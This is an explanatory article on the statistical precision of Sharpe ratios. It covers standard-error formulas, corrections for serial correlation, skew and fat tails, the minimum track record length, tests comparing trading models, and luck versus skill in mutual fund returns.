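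The units of a Sharpe ratio are confusing because the average is a return per unit of time and the volatility is a return per square root of time. Pav (2021) therefore gives the ratio's units as "per square root time" in *Using SharpeR*, a guide to a statistical software package, and recommends writing the unit beside every Sharpe ratio. In one of his examples, Exxon's shares had an annual ratio of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.41. In monthly units, the same record gives 0.042 with a standard error of 0.118. The t-statistic is 0.36 either way, because changing the units doesn't add evidence.

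A quick check on any published margin is that the ratio divided by its standard error, the t-statistic, should be close to the annual ratio times the square root of the number of years. For an annual ratio of 1 and ten years of data, that is about 3. A standard error of 0.11 would give a t-statistic of about 9, which would take about eighty years of data at that ratio.

### Testing whether the ratio is zero

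In March 2026 Hentschel argued that Lo's standard error is the wrong one for the question people ask most often, which is whether a model has any edge. A Sharpe ratio is zero exactly when the average excess return is zero, so a test of one is a test of the other. An error in estimating the volatility multiplies the measured ratio by a positive number, which cannot turn a ratio of zero into a positive one. The SR² ÷ 2 term represents that error, so the test should omit it.

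Hentschel also objected that people often put annual ratios into the formula and count the record in years, which overstates the error. At an annual ratio of 2, the volatility term is then 2² ÷ 2 = 2, which triples the variance, so the measured ratio needs about four years to become significant at the 1% level. A test of the average needs only (2.33 ÷ 2)² years, or about 1.35, where 2.33 is the t-statistic that a model with no skill exceeds 1% of the time.

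Both figures are correct, but most of the gap between them comes from the annual inputs. Lo's formula in monthly or daily units already gives nearly the same answer as the test of the average:

| Measured annual Sharpe ratio | Lo's formula, annual inputs | Lo's formula, monthly returns | Lo's formula, daily returns | Test of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.4 years | 21.9 years | 21.7 years | 21.6 years |
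| 1 | 8.1 years | 5.6 years | 5.4 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 4.1 years | 1.6 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |

The annual formula is right for someone who has only annual returns, because four or five numbers give a poor estimate of volatility. Monthly or daily returns over the same years give a far better one, as Merton's work on sampling showed. For this reason, Coleman (2017), in *How Precision of the Sharpe Ratio Improves With Monthly Data*, treats the Sharpe ratio from annual returns and the one from monthly returns scaled up to a year as separate estimators. Using the annual formula on a record with daily returns throws away information the developer has.

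Hentschel's correction is therefore worth making, but it helps most at high Sharpe ratios and does little for an ordinary model. In a three-month test with daily returns, it lowers Model A's standard error only from 2.002 to 2.000.

The volatility term still belongs in a confidence interval and in a test against any value other than zero, such as whether a model's ratio is above 0.5. In both cases the true ratio under consideration isn't zero, so an error in the volatility estimate shifts the result.

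As with Model A's four-year test, a model whose true ratio is 2 would have only about an even chance of passing after 1.35 years. For the more lenient 5% test, Pav puts the time needed for an even chance at 2.7 ÷ S² years. A hedge fund whose investors will run such a test after one year therefore needs a true ratio of about 1.65, which he considers very good, to have an even chance of keeping them.

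### What the exact distribution adds

Lo's formula is an approximation that improves as the record gets longer. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the non-central t-distribution gives an exact answer. The ordinary t-distribution describes the t-statistics that a model with no edge would produce, and the non-central version extends this to models with an edge. It depends only on the number of returns and the signal-to-noise ratio, S × √T.

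The main effect of error in the volatility estimate is to make the measured Sharpe ratio too high on average when the true ratio is positive. Suppose the true ratio is 1.0, from an average return of 10% and a volatility of 10%. If the volatility estimate is 5%, the measured ratio is 2.0, and if the estimate is 15%, the ratio is 0.67. The two volatility errors are the same size, but they don't cancel out because volatility is in the denominator, so the two ratios average 1.33.

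The bias depends only on the number of returns. Benhamou gives these values:

| Number of returns | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured ratio, as a multiple of the true one | 1.77 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

This bias matters for anyone who reports a quarter's trading as three monthly returns. Model A would then show an average ratio of 1.77 and Model B one of 0.89. The spread is an even bigger problem, because the formula for the variance has N − 3 in its denominator. With three returns the variance is infinite, and in practice three similar months can produce an extremely high ratio. With the 63 daily returns from the same quarter, the bias is only about 1%. Daily returns don't improve the estimate of the average, but they keep errors in the volatility estimate from distorting the ratio.

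The exact distribution also gives exact confidence intervals. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true ratio at which a measured value at least as high as the one observed would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true ratio at which a value at least as low would occur only 2.5% of the time. For an annual ratio of 1 from twelve monthly returns, the interval is again about −1.0 to 3.0. Coleman found that large-sample formulas like Lo's are generally good enough with more than two years of monthly data. With daily returns, a single quarter is usually enough. The interval is wide because the record is short, so a better formula would not narrow it.

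### Reading an interval that includes zero

An interval of −2.9 to 4.9 includes zero, but that doesn't show the model has no skill, because the interval also includes 2.5, the ratio of a brilliant model. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* suggests that true ratios for ordinary strategies rarely exceed 2.5. If so, the interval covers every value the developer thought plausible before the test began, and the test has ruled out hardly anything.

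Much longer records can leave the same doubt. Pav calculated a ratio of 0.51 for SPY, the S&P 500 fund, from ten years of monthly returns ending in 2012, without subtracting the return on cash. The interval ran from −0.12 to 1.1, which includes zero, but few investors would conclude from this that large American companies have no positive expected return. Apple's shares had a ratio of 1.36 over the same years, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.0, which excludes zero. Pav warns that selection bias affects this result, since someone who picks Apple as an example already knows how well it did.

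O'Connor explains why failing to reach significance means little when power is low. Missing a real edge is a *type II error*, and short tests usually miss one. Pav poses an exercise about a fund with a true ratio of 1.5 whose three-month record fails the one-sided 5% test. A fund that good has about an 82% chance of failing, so failure is the expected result.

Failing a three-month test should change a developer's opinion of a model very little. Suppose a firm tries 1,000 models, of which 100 are as good as Model A and 900 have no skill, and tests each for three months at the one-sided 5% level. Model A passes this test about 13% of the time, so about 87 of the 100 good models fail, along with about 855 of the 900 with no skill. A model that fails therefore has about a 9% chance of being as good as Model A, compared with 10% before the test.

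| | As good as Model A | No skill | Share with skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Passed | 13 | 45 | 22% |
| Failed | 87 | 855 | 9% |

A model that fails the test has a 9% chance of being good, compared with 10% before the test, so a failure should barely change the developer's opinion of it. Throwing out every model that fails would discard 87 of the 100 good ones. A pass is stronger evidence, but nearly four in five of the models that pass have no skill.

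The share of passing models that are good depends heavily on how many good ones there were to begin with. If half of the 1,000 had been as good as Model A, 72% of those that passed would have been good. O'Connor makes this point about funds, using a result by John Ioannidis. A cheap fund that resembles its benchmark may have about even odds of beating it, but an adviser who charges 0.5% to 1% a year may have far lower odds after fees, which would make a significant result much less convincing.

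O'Connor argues that low power can also cause false discoveries indirectly. A developer who rejects a good model because of a statistically insignificant result will probably test others, and each has its own chance of passing by luck. This favours the model whose three months looked best, which may be no better than the rejected one.

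## Correcting for correlated, skewed and fat-tailed returns

The confidence intervals and test lengths so far assume that a model's returns are independent and follow a bell curve. Real trading returns often violate both assumptions, and the common violations make a short record look more convincing than it is.

### When one month resembles the last

*Serial correlation*, or autocorrelation, is the correlation between a model's returns and its earlier returns. With a monthly autocorrelation of 0.3, a month that beats the average by 1 percentage point is followed, on average, by one that beats it by 0.3 points. Good and bad months then tend to come in runs and cancel less over a year, so annual volatility is more than √12 times monthly volatility.

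People usually turn a monthly Sharpe ratio into an annual one by multiplying it by √12. Lo showed that this works only in special circumstances, and derived the general rule:

annual ratio = monthly ratio × 12 ÷ √(12 + 2 × (11ρ₁ + 10ρ₂ + 9ρ₃ + … + ρ₁₁))

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between returns one month apart, ρ₂ between returns two months apart, and so on. A year has 11 pairs of months one month apart and 10 pairs two months apart, and each pair adds twice its correlation to the variance of the yearly total. If all the correlations are zero, the multiplier is 12 ÷ √12, which is √12 again.

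Suppose a model has a monthly ratio of 0.289, which the usual conversion turns into an annual ratio of 1. Its autocorrelation is 0.3 at one month, 0.09 at two months, 0.027 at three and so on. The sum in the brackets is then 4.53, the square root is 4.59 and the multiplier is 2.61 instead of 3.46. The corrected annual ratio is 0.75, so the usual conversion overstates it by about a third. With an autocorrelation of −0.3, the corrected ratio would be 1.33, so the usual conversion would understate it.

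A developer who expects an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would plan a test of about six years to get 80% power, but if the ratio is 0.75, the test needs about eleven years.

In an illustration using mutual funds and hedge funds, Lo found that the usual conversion overstated a hedge fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and that correcting for serial correlation could change the funds' rankings dramatically. The 65% is the worst case, so it isn't an estimate for the typical fund. If the correlation fades as in the earlier example, an overstatement of that size requires a monthly autocorrelation of about 0.5.

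Such a high autocorrelation is odd, because a manager who could see it would trade more after good months and less after bad ones until it disappeared. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003) studied 908 hedge funds in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* and concluded that the most likely cause is assets that rarely trade. Without a recent market price, a fund may value these assets by extrapolating from old trades or by using dealers' quotes, which tend to move smoothly. Some managers may also smooth their results deliberately. The reported returns then vary less than the true ones, which raises the Sharpe ratio.

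If a fund's true monthly returns are independent, but it reports the average of this month's return and last month's, the reported variance is half the true variance and the monthly Sharpe ratio comes out 41% too high. Neighbouring reported returns then have a correlation of 0.5, which lowers Lo's multiplier to 2.50. Multiplying the inflated monthly ratio by 2.50 gives an annual ratio within about 2% of the true one.

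This problem is much smaller for models that trade futures or large stocks at current prices. It could easily arise in a paper account that holds thinly traded bonds or small cryptocurrencies and values them at the last trade, just as Merton's stock index used stale closing prices.

### Lopsided returns and extreme days

*Skewness* measures how lopsided a set of returns is. A bell curve has a skewness of zero, and skewness is negative when the largest losses are bigger than the largest gains. *Kurtosis* measures how much of the variation comes from extreme returns. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and returns with a higher kurtosis have *fat tails*.

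In 2002 Elmar Mertens extended Lo's formula to returns of any such shape. López de Prado, in *The Sharp Razor*, a set of slides on the subject, gives the result:

standard error of SR = √((1 + SR² ÷ 2 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 3) × SR² ÷ 4) ÷ N)

SR is again the Sharpe ratio per period and N the number of returns. Negative skewness increases the error because a record that happens to contain few large losses has too high an average and too low a volatility, and both raise the ratio. Fat tails increase the error because a few extreme days largely determine the volatility estimate. López de Prado stops at kurtosis because estimates of finer features of the distribution's shape become very inaccurate.

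The *Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio*, which Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, introduced in 2012, uses this error to compare a measured ratio with a benchmark ratio, SR*:

Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio = Φ((SR − SR*) × √(N − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4))

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard errors, so a value 1.64 standard errors above the benchmark scores 95%.

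López de Prado's example is a fund with 24 monthly returns that average 3.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.9%. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.458 a month, or 1.59 a year. But its skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2, so it has had some severe losses. If the returns followed a bell curve, the monthly ratio would have a standard error of 0.22 and the fund would score 98.2% against a benchmark of zero. Correcting for skewness and kurtosis raises the standard error to 0.34 and lowers the score to 91.3%, below the usual 95% threshold. A third year with the same statistics would raise the score to 95.3%.

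The 91.3% is an estimate of how often a fund with no skill would do worse than this one, not the chance that the manager has skill.

### The minimum track record length

Turning the formula around gives the number of returns a record needs before its score reaches a chosen level, which Bailey and López de Prado call the minimum track record length:

minimum length = 1 + (1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4) × (z ÷ (SR − SR*))²

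For 95% confidence, z is 1.64. If monthly returns give a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and the benchmark is zero, SR is 0.289 and SR² is 0.083. With bell-curve returns, the first bracket is 1.04 and (1.64 ÷ 0.289)² is about 32.5, so the required track record is about 35 months. With a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 6, the first bracket rises to 1.39 and the required track record to about 46 months.

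Showing that a Sharpe ratio is above a positive benchmark takes longer than showing it is above zero. According to López de Prado's tables, it takes 3.2 years of monthly returns to show that a measured ratio of 2 is really above 1 if the returns follow a bell curve, and 5.0 years if they have a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

Bailey and López de Prado recommend reporting a skewed, fat-tailed record at the highest frequency at which the returns are still independent. The penalty for skew and fat tails depends on the Sharpe ratio per period, which is much smaller for a day than for a month. If daily returns had the same skewness of −1 and kurtosis of 6, the required record would shrink from 46 months to about 35, compared with 32.5 for normally distributed daily returns.

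López de Prado applied the method to monthly data on 32 hedge-fund indices from 2000 to 2011. Only nine had an annual ratio above 0.5 with 95% confidence. The shape of the return distribution strongly affected how much data each style needed. Relative-value funds, which bet on price gaps between similar securities, had a measured ratio of 1.63 and needed 3.7 years of data to show that the true ratio was above zero. Macro funds, which bet on broad economic trends, had a lower ratio of 1.32 but needed only 1.6 years. These estimates do not account for serial correlation, which is common in hedge-fund returns, so some are probably too short.

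The minimum length protects only against false positives, which are models without skill that pass. It does little to keep a good model from failing. Model A would pass a 35-month test only about half the time, for the same reason as in its four-year test. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, a working paper by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists neglect of a test's power among five common mistakes.

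### Returns that are both correlated and skewed

Mertens' formula does not hold in general for serially correlated returns, contrary to a claim in López de Prado's slides. With an autocorrelation of 0.3 that fades as before, the variance of the average return is 1.86 times as large as for independent returns, and the formula has no term that accounts for this.

López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, supply the missing piece, an approximate formula for returns that are both non-normal and serially correlated. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a software guide that implements the method, gives it in this form:

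standard error of SR = √((a − b × skewness × SR + c × (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4) ÷ N)

The three multipliers depend only on the one-period autocorrelation, ρ. They are a = (1 + ρ)² / (1 − ρ²), b = (1 + ρ + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²) and c = (1 + ρ²) / (1 − ρ²). If ρ is zero, all three equal 1 and the formula reduces to Mertens'. The table shows how much larger the standard error is than in Lo's basic formula. The last row is the fund from the slides, with an autocorrelation of 0.2, and the other rows are for a measured annual ratio of 1.

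| Returns | Autocorrelation | Skewness | Kurtosis | Increase in standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0 | −1 | 6 | 3% |
| Daily | 0.1 | −1 | 6 | 14% |
| Monthly | 0 | −1 | 6 | 16% |
| Monthly | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 35% |
| Monthly | 0.3 | −1 | 6 | 53% |
| Monthly (the fund) | 0.2 | −2.4 | 10.2 | 77% |

For an ordinary model with independent daily returns, the correction is tiny. It raises Model A's standard error after three months from 2.0 to about 2.1, and the record was already uninformative at 2.0. The correction is worth making for monthly records, illiquid assets and ratios that are high in each period.

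The new method also changes the test of whether a model has any edge at all, because it calculates the error as if the benchmark were the true ratio. When the benchmark is zero, the terms for skewness and kurtosis vanish and only the serial correlation remains. Hentschel objected to using Lo's volatility term in the same test for the same reason. The fund then scores 96.6%, compared with 91.3% under the 2012 formula, and the guide puts its minimum length at 19.5 months, less than the 24 months it has. Against a benchmark of 0.1 a month, the minimum is 39.4 months. For an annual ratio of 1 with uncorrelated monthly returns, the minimum against zero is 32.5 months whatever the skewness, instead of 35 or 46.

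The lower figure is right for long records but too lenient for short, negatively skewed ones. The Edgeworth expansion, a standard refinement of the bell-curve approximation, suggests that a model with no skill and a skewness of −1 passes a 5% test on 32 monthly returns about 7% of the time. With the fund's skewness and 24 returns, it passes about 10% of the time. A developer with a short record that includes a few bad losses would do better to use the older, stricter length.

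A fund can pass the test and still have no skill. A strategy without skill would match or beat this fund's result only 3.4% of the time. Yet if only one strategy in ten has skill, and those that do have a ratio of 0.5 a month, the guide calculates a 36% chance that the fund has none.

### Calm and turbulent spells

Market volatility also comes in clusters, meaning that days of similar volatility tend to follow one another. The usual model is GARCH(1,1), in which today's variance is a weighted sum of a constant, yesterday's squared return and yesterday's variance. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the error of the Sharpe ratio when returns behave this way.

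Volatility clustering does not make the direction of returns predictable, so it mainly increases the error in the volatility and barely changes the error in the average return. Its effect on the error in the Sharpe ratio is therefore small for ordinary models and large for exceptional ones. Suppose each day's variance puts a weight of 8% on the previous day's squared return and 90% on the previous day's variance, and the daily shocks follow a bell curve. In a long record of daily returns, clustering then makes the standard error less than 4% larger than Lo's formula gives for an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, and about 45% larger for a ratio of 4.

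When returns are more extreme, the bell-curve approximation itself can fail. Lo's formula and its successors assume that the error in the average squared return shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues show that this assumption restricts how returns can behave. If the weights in the example were 15% and 84%, the volatility would still be finite but the kurtosis would be infinite. The kurtosis measured from any actual record would be finite but would tend to grow as the record got longer, and the error in the volatility would shrink more slowly than the formulas assume. According to KUST Review, the magazine of Khalifa University, where Porcu teaches, the usual approximation needs corrections when tails are light and can break down when they are so heavy that some of these quantities do not exist. A test of whether the ratio is zero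 is more robust, because the volatility error drops out of it.

For most developers, uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio is a larger concern than the pattern of returns. *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) simulated three years of trading for strategies with various return patterns and measured the maximum loss that only a tenth of simulations exceeded. Allowing for a realistic margin of error in the Sharpe ratio raised this loss to 1.48 times its value for bell-curve returns with a known ratio. No single trading style's return pattern had as large an effect.

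### The crash that is not in the record

All of these corrections use the skewness and kurtosis of the observed returns. Some strategies make small gains most of the time and lose heavily once in a long while. The classic example is selling insurance against a market fall, where the seller collects a premium every month until the market falls.

Suppose such a strategy earns an average of 0.5% above cash in 49 months out of 50, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and loses 24.5% in the other month. The gains add up to 24.5%, so the average excess return and the true Sharpe ratio are both zero. The strategy's true volatility is about 12% a year, close to Model A's.

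If a crash has a 2% chance of happening in any month, 94% of three-month tests contain none. In those tests the insurance seller has an expected annual ratio of about 3.5 and a volatility of under 2% a year. Over the same quarter, its measured ratio is higher than Model A's about three times in four. One-year tests contain no crash 78% of the time, and four-year tests contain none 38% of the time.

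The formulas make things worse here, because the crash-free months have no skewness or fat tails to correct for. A monthly Sharpe ratio of 1 over twelve such months gives a Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio of 99.7% and a minimum track record length of about five months. Model A, which really makes money, needs almost three years by the same formula. The skewness turns sharply negative only after the crash, and the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio collapses then too.

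A strategy's positions can show risks that its returns do not yet show. A developer who sees that a model has sold a large amount of insurance can work out what it would lose if the market fell by 20% in a day, even if no such fall happened during the test. From returns alone, a model with a steady edge can look identical to one that has not yet suffered a large loss.

A long record can mislead too, as the reported returns of Fairfield Sentry show. The fund fed money to Bernard Madoff, whose fraud came to light in December 2008. Portfolio Optimizer's *The Sharpe Stability Ratio* calculates a monthly Sharpe ratio of 1.19 for the fund from November 1990 to October 2008, against 0.19 for the S&P 500, and a Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio of 1, the highest possible score. The fund's returns were invented, while an insurance seller's are real, but in both cases the score is only as reliable as the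 returns used to calculate it. Portfolio Optimizer uses the fund as a benchmark for implausibly good results. It divides the average Sharpe ratio over rolling 36-month windows by a measure of how much that ratio varies, which gives 1.55 for Fairfield Sentry and 0.37 for the S&P 500. It regards a result of about 1.5 over twenty years as highly suspicious.

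## Ranking models against each other

A developer choosing between two models needs far more data than one checking whether a single model makes money. Model A's expected t-statistic against cash reaches 2 after four years. If its returns are uncorrelated with Model B's, the expected t-statistic on the difference between their returns reaches 2 only after 32 years.

The test takes eight times as long for two reasons. The gap between the true ratios is 0.5, half of Model A's own ratio, which makes the test four times as long. Both records also contain luck, which doubles the variance.

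### Luck that two models share

Each measured annual Sharpe ratio has a variance of about 1 ÷ T, where T is the length of the record in years. If the two models' returns are unrelated, the variance of the gap is the sum, 2 ÷ T. If the returns are correlated, some of the luck helps or hurts both models at once and cancels when one ratio is subtracted from the other. With ρ as the correlation between the two models' returns:

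variance of the gap ≈ 2 × (1 − ρ) ÷ T

After three months (T = 0.25), the variance for unrelated models is 8 and the standard error is 2.8, more than five times the true gap of 0.5. The worse model then has the higher measured ratio 43% of the time.

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap, three months | Chance that B beats A | Expected t-statistic of 2 | 80% power, one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
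| 0 | 2.8 | 43% | 32 years | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 40% | 16 years | 25 years |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 29% | 3.2 years | 5 years |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 4% | 4 months | 6 months |

Comparing A with B is easier than testing A alone only when the correlation between them is above about 0.88. Many pairs of stock-picking models that always hold stocks will exceed that level, but a stock model and a currency model will fall far below it.

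The bottom row of the table is unrealistic. At a correlation of 0.9, buying Model A's positions and selling Model B's would earn 5% a year with a volatility of 4.5%, a Sharpe ratio of 1.1. At a correlation of 0.99, the same trade would have a Sharpe ratio of 3.5, which almost nobody achieves. Models that trade nearly alike therefore tend to have nearly equal true Sharpe ratios. If the gap between them is 0.1 at a correlation of 0.99, it takes eight years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2.

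The short formula leaves out errors in the two volatility estimates. Christoph Memmel published the fuller version in 2003. With SR_A and SR_B as the ratios per period and N as the number of returns, it is:

variance of the gap = (2 × (1 − ρ) + (SR_A² + SR_B² − 2 × ρ² × SR_A × SR_B) ÷ 2) ÷ N

This test needs the volatility term, unlike Hentschel's test of a single ratio against zero, because two models can have equal ratios well above zero. For Models A and B with daily returns, the term adds less than half a percent to the variance.

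### Setting up a fair comparison

The formula is a strong reason to test models on the same market, dates and list of assets. A developer who tests Model A from January to March and Model B from April to June loses the correlation between their results, so the top row of the table applies.

To compare the models, the developer scales both to the same volatility, subtracts B's return from A's on each day, and divides the average difference by its standard error. Daily data don't make this test more powerful, as O'Connor shows, but they give a better estimate of the correlation between the models. With 63 daily pairs of returns, an estimated correlation of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02, while three monthly pairs give almost no information about the correlation.

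Subtracting one model's returns from another's removes the market's movement only if both models have the same exposure to it. Suppose one stock model gains 1.2% for every 1% rise in the market and another gains 0.8%. In a quarter when the market beats cash by 10%, the first will finish four percentage points ahead even if it picked no better stocks. An analyst can correct for this by regressing each model's daily excess returns on the market's to estimate its exposure, then subtracting the exposure times the market's excess return from the model's excess return. The average of what remains is the model's *alpha*.

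A short daily record gives a fairly good estimate of market exposure. If the market's volatility is 17% and the volatility of the model's other movements is 10%, the estimate from 63 days has a standard error of about 0.07. Alpha remains as noisy as any other average, so removing the market's effect makes the comparison between models fairer, but it still takes a long time.

### Testing the gap

J. D. Jobson and Bob Korkie published the standard test in 1981. It divides the measured gap by its standard error and treats a result beyond about 2 as significant. Their variance formula for the gap was wrong, and O'Connor lists two further errors in the paper. Jobson and Korkie claimed to have found a more powerful statistic, and they claimed that the test has low power whatever the correlation. Memmel corrected the formula and the first claim, and Opdyke (2007), in *Comparing Sharpe ratios*, corrected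 the second.

Memmel's version still assumes independent, bell-curve returns. *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2008) drops that assumption and uses a *bootstrap*, which builds artificial records by drawing repeatedly from the real one. The method draws random blocks of consecutive months until the new record is as long as the original. Each month keeps both funds' returns together, which preserves the correlation between them, and the blocks preserve runs of good, bad or volatile months. The spread of the gap between the two Sharpe ratios across thousands of such records gives a confidence interval, and the ratios count as different only if the interval excludes zero.

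To check the method, Ledoit and Wolf simulated pairs of strategies with equal true ratios and 120 returns each. A sound 5% test should find a difference in 5% of these pairs.

| Simulated returns | Memmel's test | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, bell curve | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Independent, fat tails | 10.7% | 5.0% |
| Clustered volatility, fat tails | 7.4% | 5.7% |
| Serially correlated, fat tails | 14.5% | 5.1% |

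They also compared real funds over the ten years from 1994 to 2003. Two Fidelity mutual funds had monthly ratios of 0.108 and 0.011. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good funds, was 3.9% with Memmel's test and 9.2% with the bootstrap. For two hedge funds with monthly ratios of 1.461 and 1.014, Memmel's test gave 1.0% and the bootstrap gave 29.4%. At ratios that high, the volatility term makes up over 40% of the variance in Memmel's formula.

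### Why a better test is not enough

O'Connor criticizes Ledoit and Wolf for fixing false alarms but never discussing power, the chance that a test detects a real gap. He calculated that the two hedge funds' returns had a correlation of zero. Even if the true gap were 0.6 a month, larger than the measured gap, the test would have detected it only 29% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap ran from −0.39 to 1.28 a month, so ten years of data left it unclear which fund was better.

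Ordinary stock portfolios take even longer to tell apart. O'Connor compares a benchmark with an annual ratio of 0.35 to a portfolio with 0.52, correlated at 0.8. With thirty years of monthly returns, a two-sided 5% test has a 32% chance of detecting the difference, and with a century it has a 78% chance. When he cut one simulation from 360 months to 36, the test's chance of detecting a difference fell from about 93% to below 20%, and the p-values scattered across the range from 0 to 1. He likens such a test to a random number generator and objects to choosing portfolios by it.

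Even when two models' returns are highly correlated, the test can miss a real difference between them. Opdyke found significant differences among 20 mutual funds using three years of weekly data and took this as a sign that the test had good power. O'Connor replies that the funds were built in much the same way, so many of the true differences must have been small, and that 122 of the 190 pairs showed no significant difference.

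For Models A and B, a one-sided 5% test after three months would detect the gap 14% of the time at a correlation of 0.9 and 7% of the time at zero. O'Connor recommends reporting confidence intervals instead. He also suggests testing whether the data can rule out a gap large enough to matter, such as 0.14 a year. When he applied this second test to published comparisons that had found no significant difference, it ruled out such a gap in seven of nine cases with a decade of data and in none of 15 with three years.

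He is right to object to treating the test's result as knowledge. A developer who has to choose today should still take the model with the higher measured ratio if nothing else distinguishes the models. If their returns are unrelated, this picks Model A 57% of the time, slightly better than a coin toss.

### The best of many models without skill

League tables add another problem, because the model at the top is there partly for having been lucky. Suppose N models have no skill and their returns are unrelated. Each measured annual ratio is then a draw from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √T. The highest of ten such draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and the highest of a hundred is 2.51 above it. Hence:

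expected best ratio = (average highest of N bell-curve draws) ÷ √T

| Models without skill | Three months | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The winner of a three-month contest among ten useless models will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 3. Model A has about a 20% chance of finishing first against nine useless models, compared with 10% for another useless model in its place. Against 99 useless models, Model A's chance is about 3%.

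*Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2019) credits Bailey and López de Prado with bringing a formula for this expected maximum to trading strategies. The same quantity is used to correct backtests picked from many tries. Pav also explains that correlation between the models lowers the maximum, since ten models that trade alike count as fewer than ten separate attempts. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum for ten models over three months falls from 3.1 to 2.2. Correlated models also rise and fall together, so in a good quarter all of them can look skilled.

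Another paper, Pav (2019), in *A post hoc test on the Sharpe ratio*, deals with gaps inside a table. It adapts a method that the statistician John Tukey devised for comparing many averages, and gives the smallest gap that would be significant between any two entries:

required gap = q × √((1 − ρ) ÷ T)

The multiplier q grows with the number of models and is 4.47 for ten models at the 5% level. After three months, the measured ratios of two models in a table of ten must differ by 8.9 for the difference to be significant at that level if the models' returns are unrelated, and by 2.8 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. After a year, the required differences are 4.5 and 1.4.

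Pav applied the test to the 34 mutual funds that William Sharpe ranked in the paper that introduced his ratio. From 1954 to 1963, their ratios ran from 0.55 to 1.09. Pav had no monthly returns, so he guessed a correlation of 0.85, which makes the required gap 0.68. The best and worst funds were only 0.54 apart, too close to tell apart by this test. Pav finds it curious that Sharpe nevertheless saw some link between these ratios and the funds' later ones.

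The test also misses many real differences. In simulations of 16 strategies over four years, with one good strategy and 15 useless ones, it had at least a 50% chance of detecting the difference only when the good strategy had a high ratio or the returns were highly correlated.

### Luck and skill in mutual funds

Economists have spent decades asking how much of fund managers' rankings is due to luck. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) tested whether the results of 3,156 actively managed US stock funds, from January 1984 to September 2006, were spread more widely than luck would produce. Fama and French avoided the usual approach of checking whether last year's winners win again, because short-term rankings are "largely based on noise".

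The study estimated each fund's alpha after allowing for its exposure to the market, small companies and cheap stocks. It then subtracted this alpha from the fund's monthly returns, which left a record with the same ups and downs but no skill. To simulate new records, it drew 273 months at random, with repeats, using the same months for every fund so that the funds still moved together, and re-estimated every alpha. It did this 10,000 times. The table compares the t-statistics of the alphas in the real and simulated records.

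| Position among the funds | Simulated, no alpha | Actual, after costs | Actual, before fund expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After costs, the top 1% of funds did about as well as the top 1% in simulations where every manager has just enough skill to cover costs. When Fama and French also allowed for momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, the real funds did slightly worse than the simulated ones. Before expenses, the best funds did better and the worst did worse than luck would predict, which suggests that some managers add value and others destroy it.

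The results before expenses are consistent with true alphas that average zero and have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. About one fund in six would then have a true alpha above 1.25%. A fund with an alpha of 1.25% and a volatility of 5% a year relative to its benchmark would need 64 years of returns to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. Cochrane points out in *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* that the method can show that some managers have skill without identifying them. Similarly, the scores in a large contest between trading models might be spread too widely for luck alone to explain, without showing which model is best.

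In 2006, Robert Kosowski and colleagues had used similar data and their own bootstrap to reach a much more favourable conclusion, that a substantial fraction of funds outperform. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on funds whose skill they had set themselves. They took the returns of 186 real funds from 1984 to 1988, set every fund's alpha to zero, and in some runs then gave 5% of the funds an information ratio of 0.75.

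Fama and French's method, applied to all funds with at least eight months of data, detected the skilled funds at most 15% of the time at the 10% significance level. It is weak because of funds with short histories. A random draw of months may include only a few in which such a fund existed, and so few returns can produce a very large t-statistic by chance. This makes luck appear to produce bigger winners than it does, so skilled funds no longer stand out.

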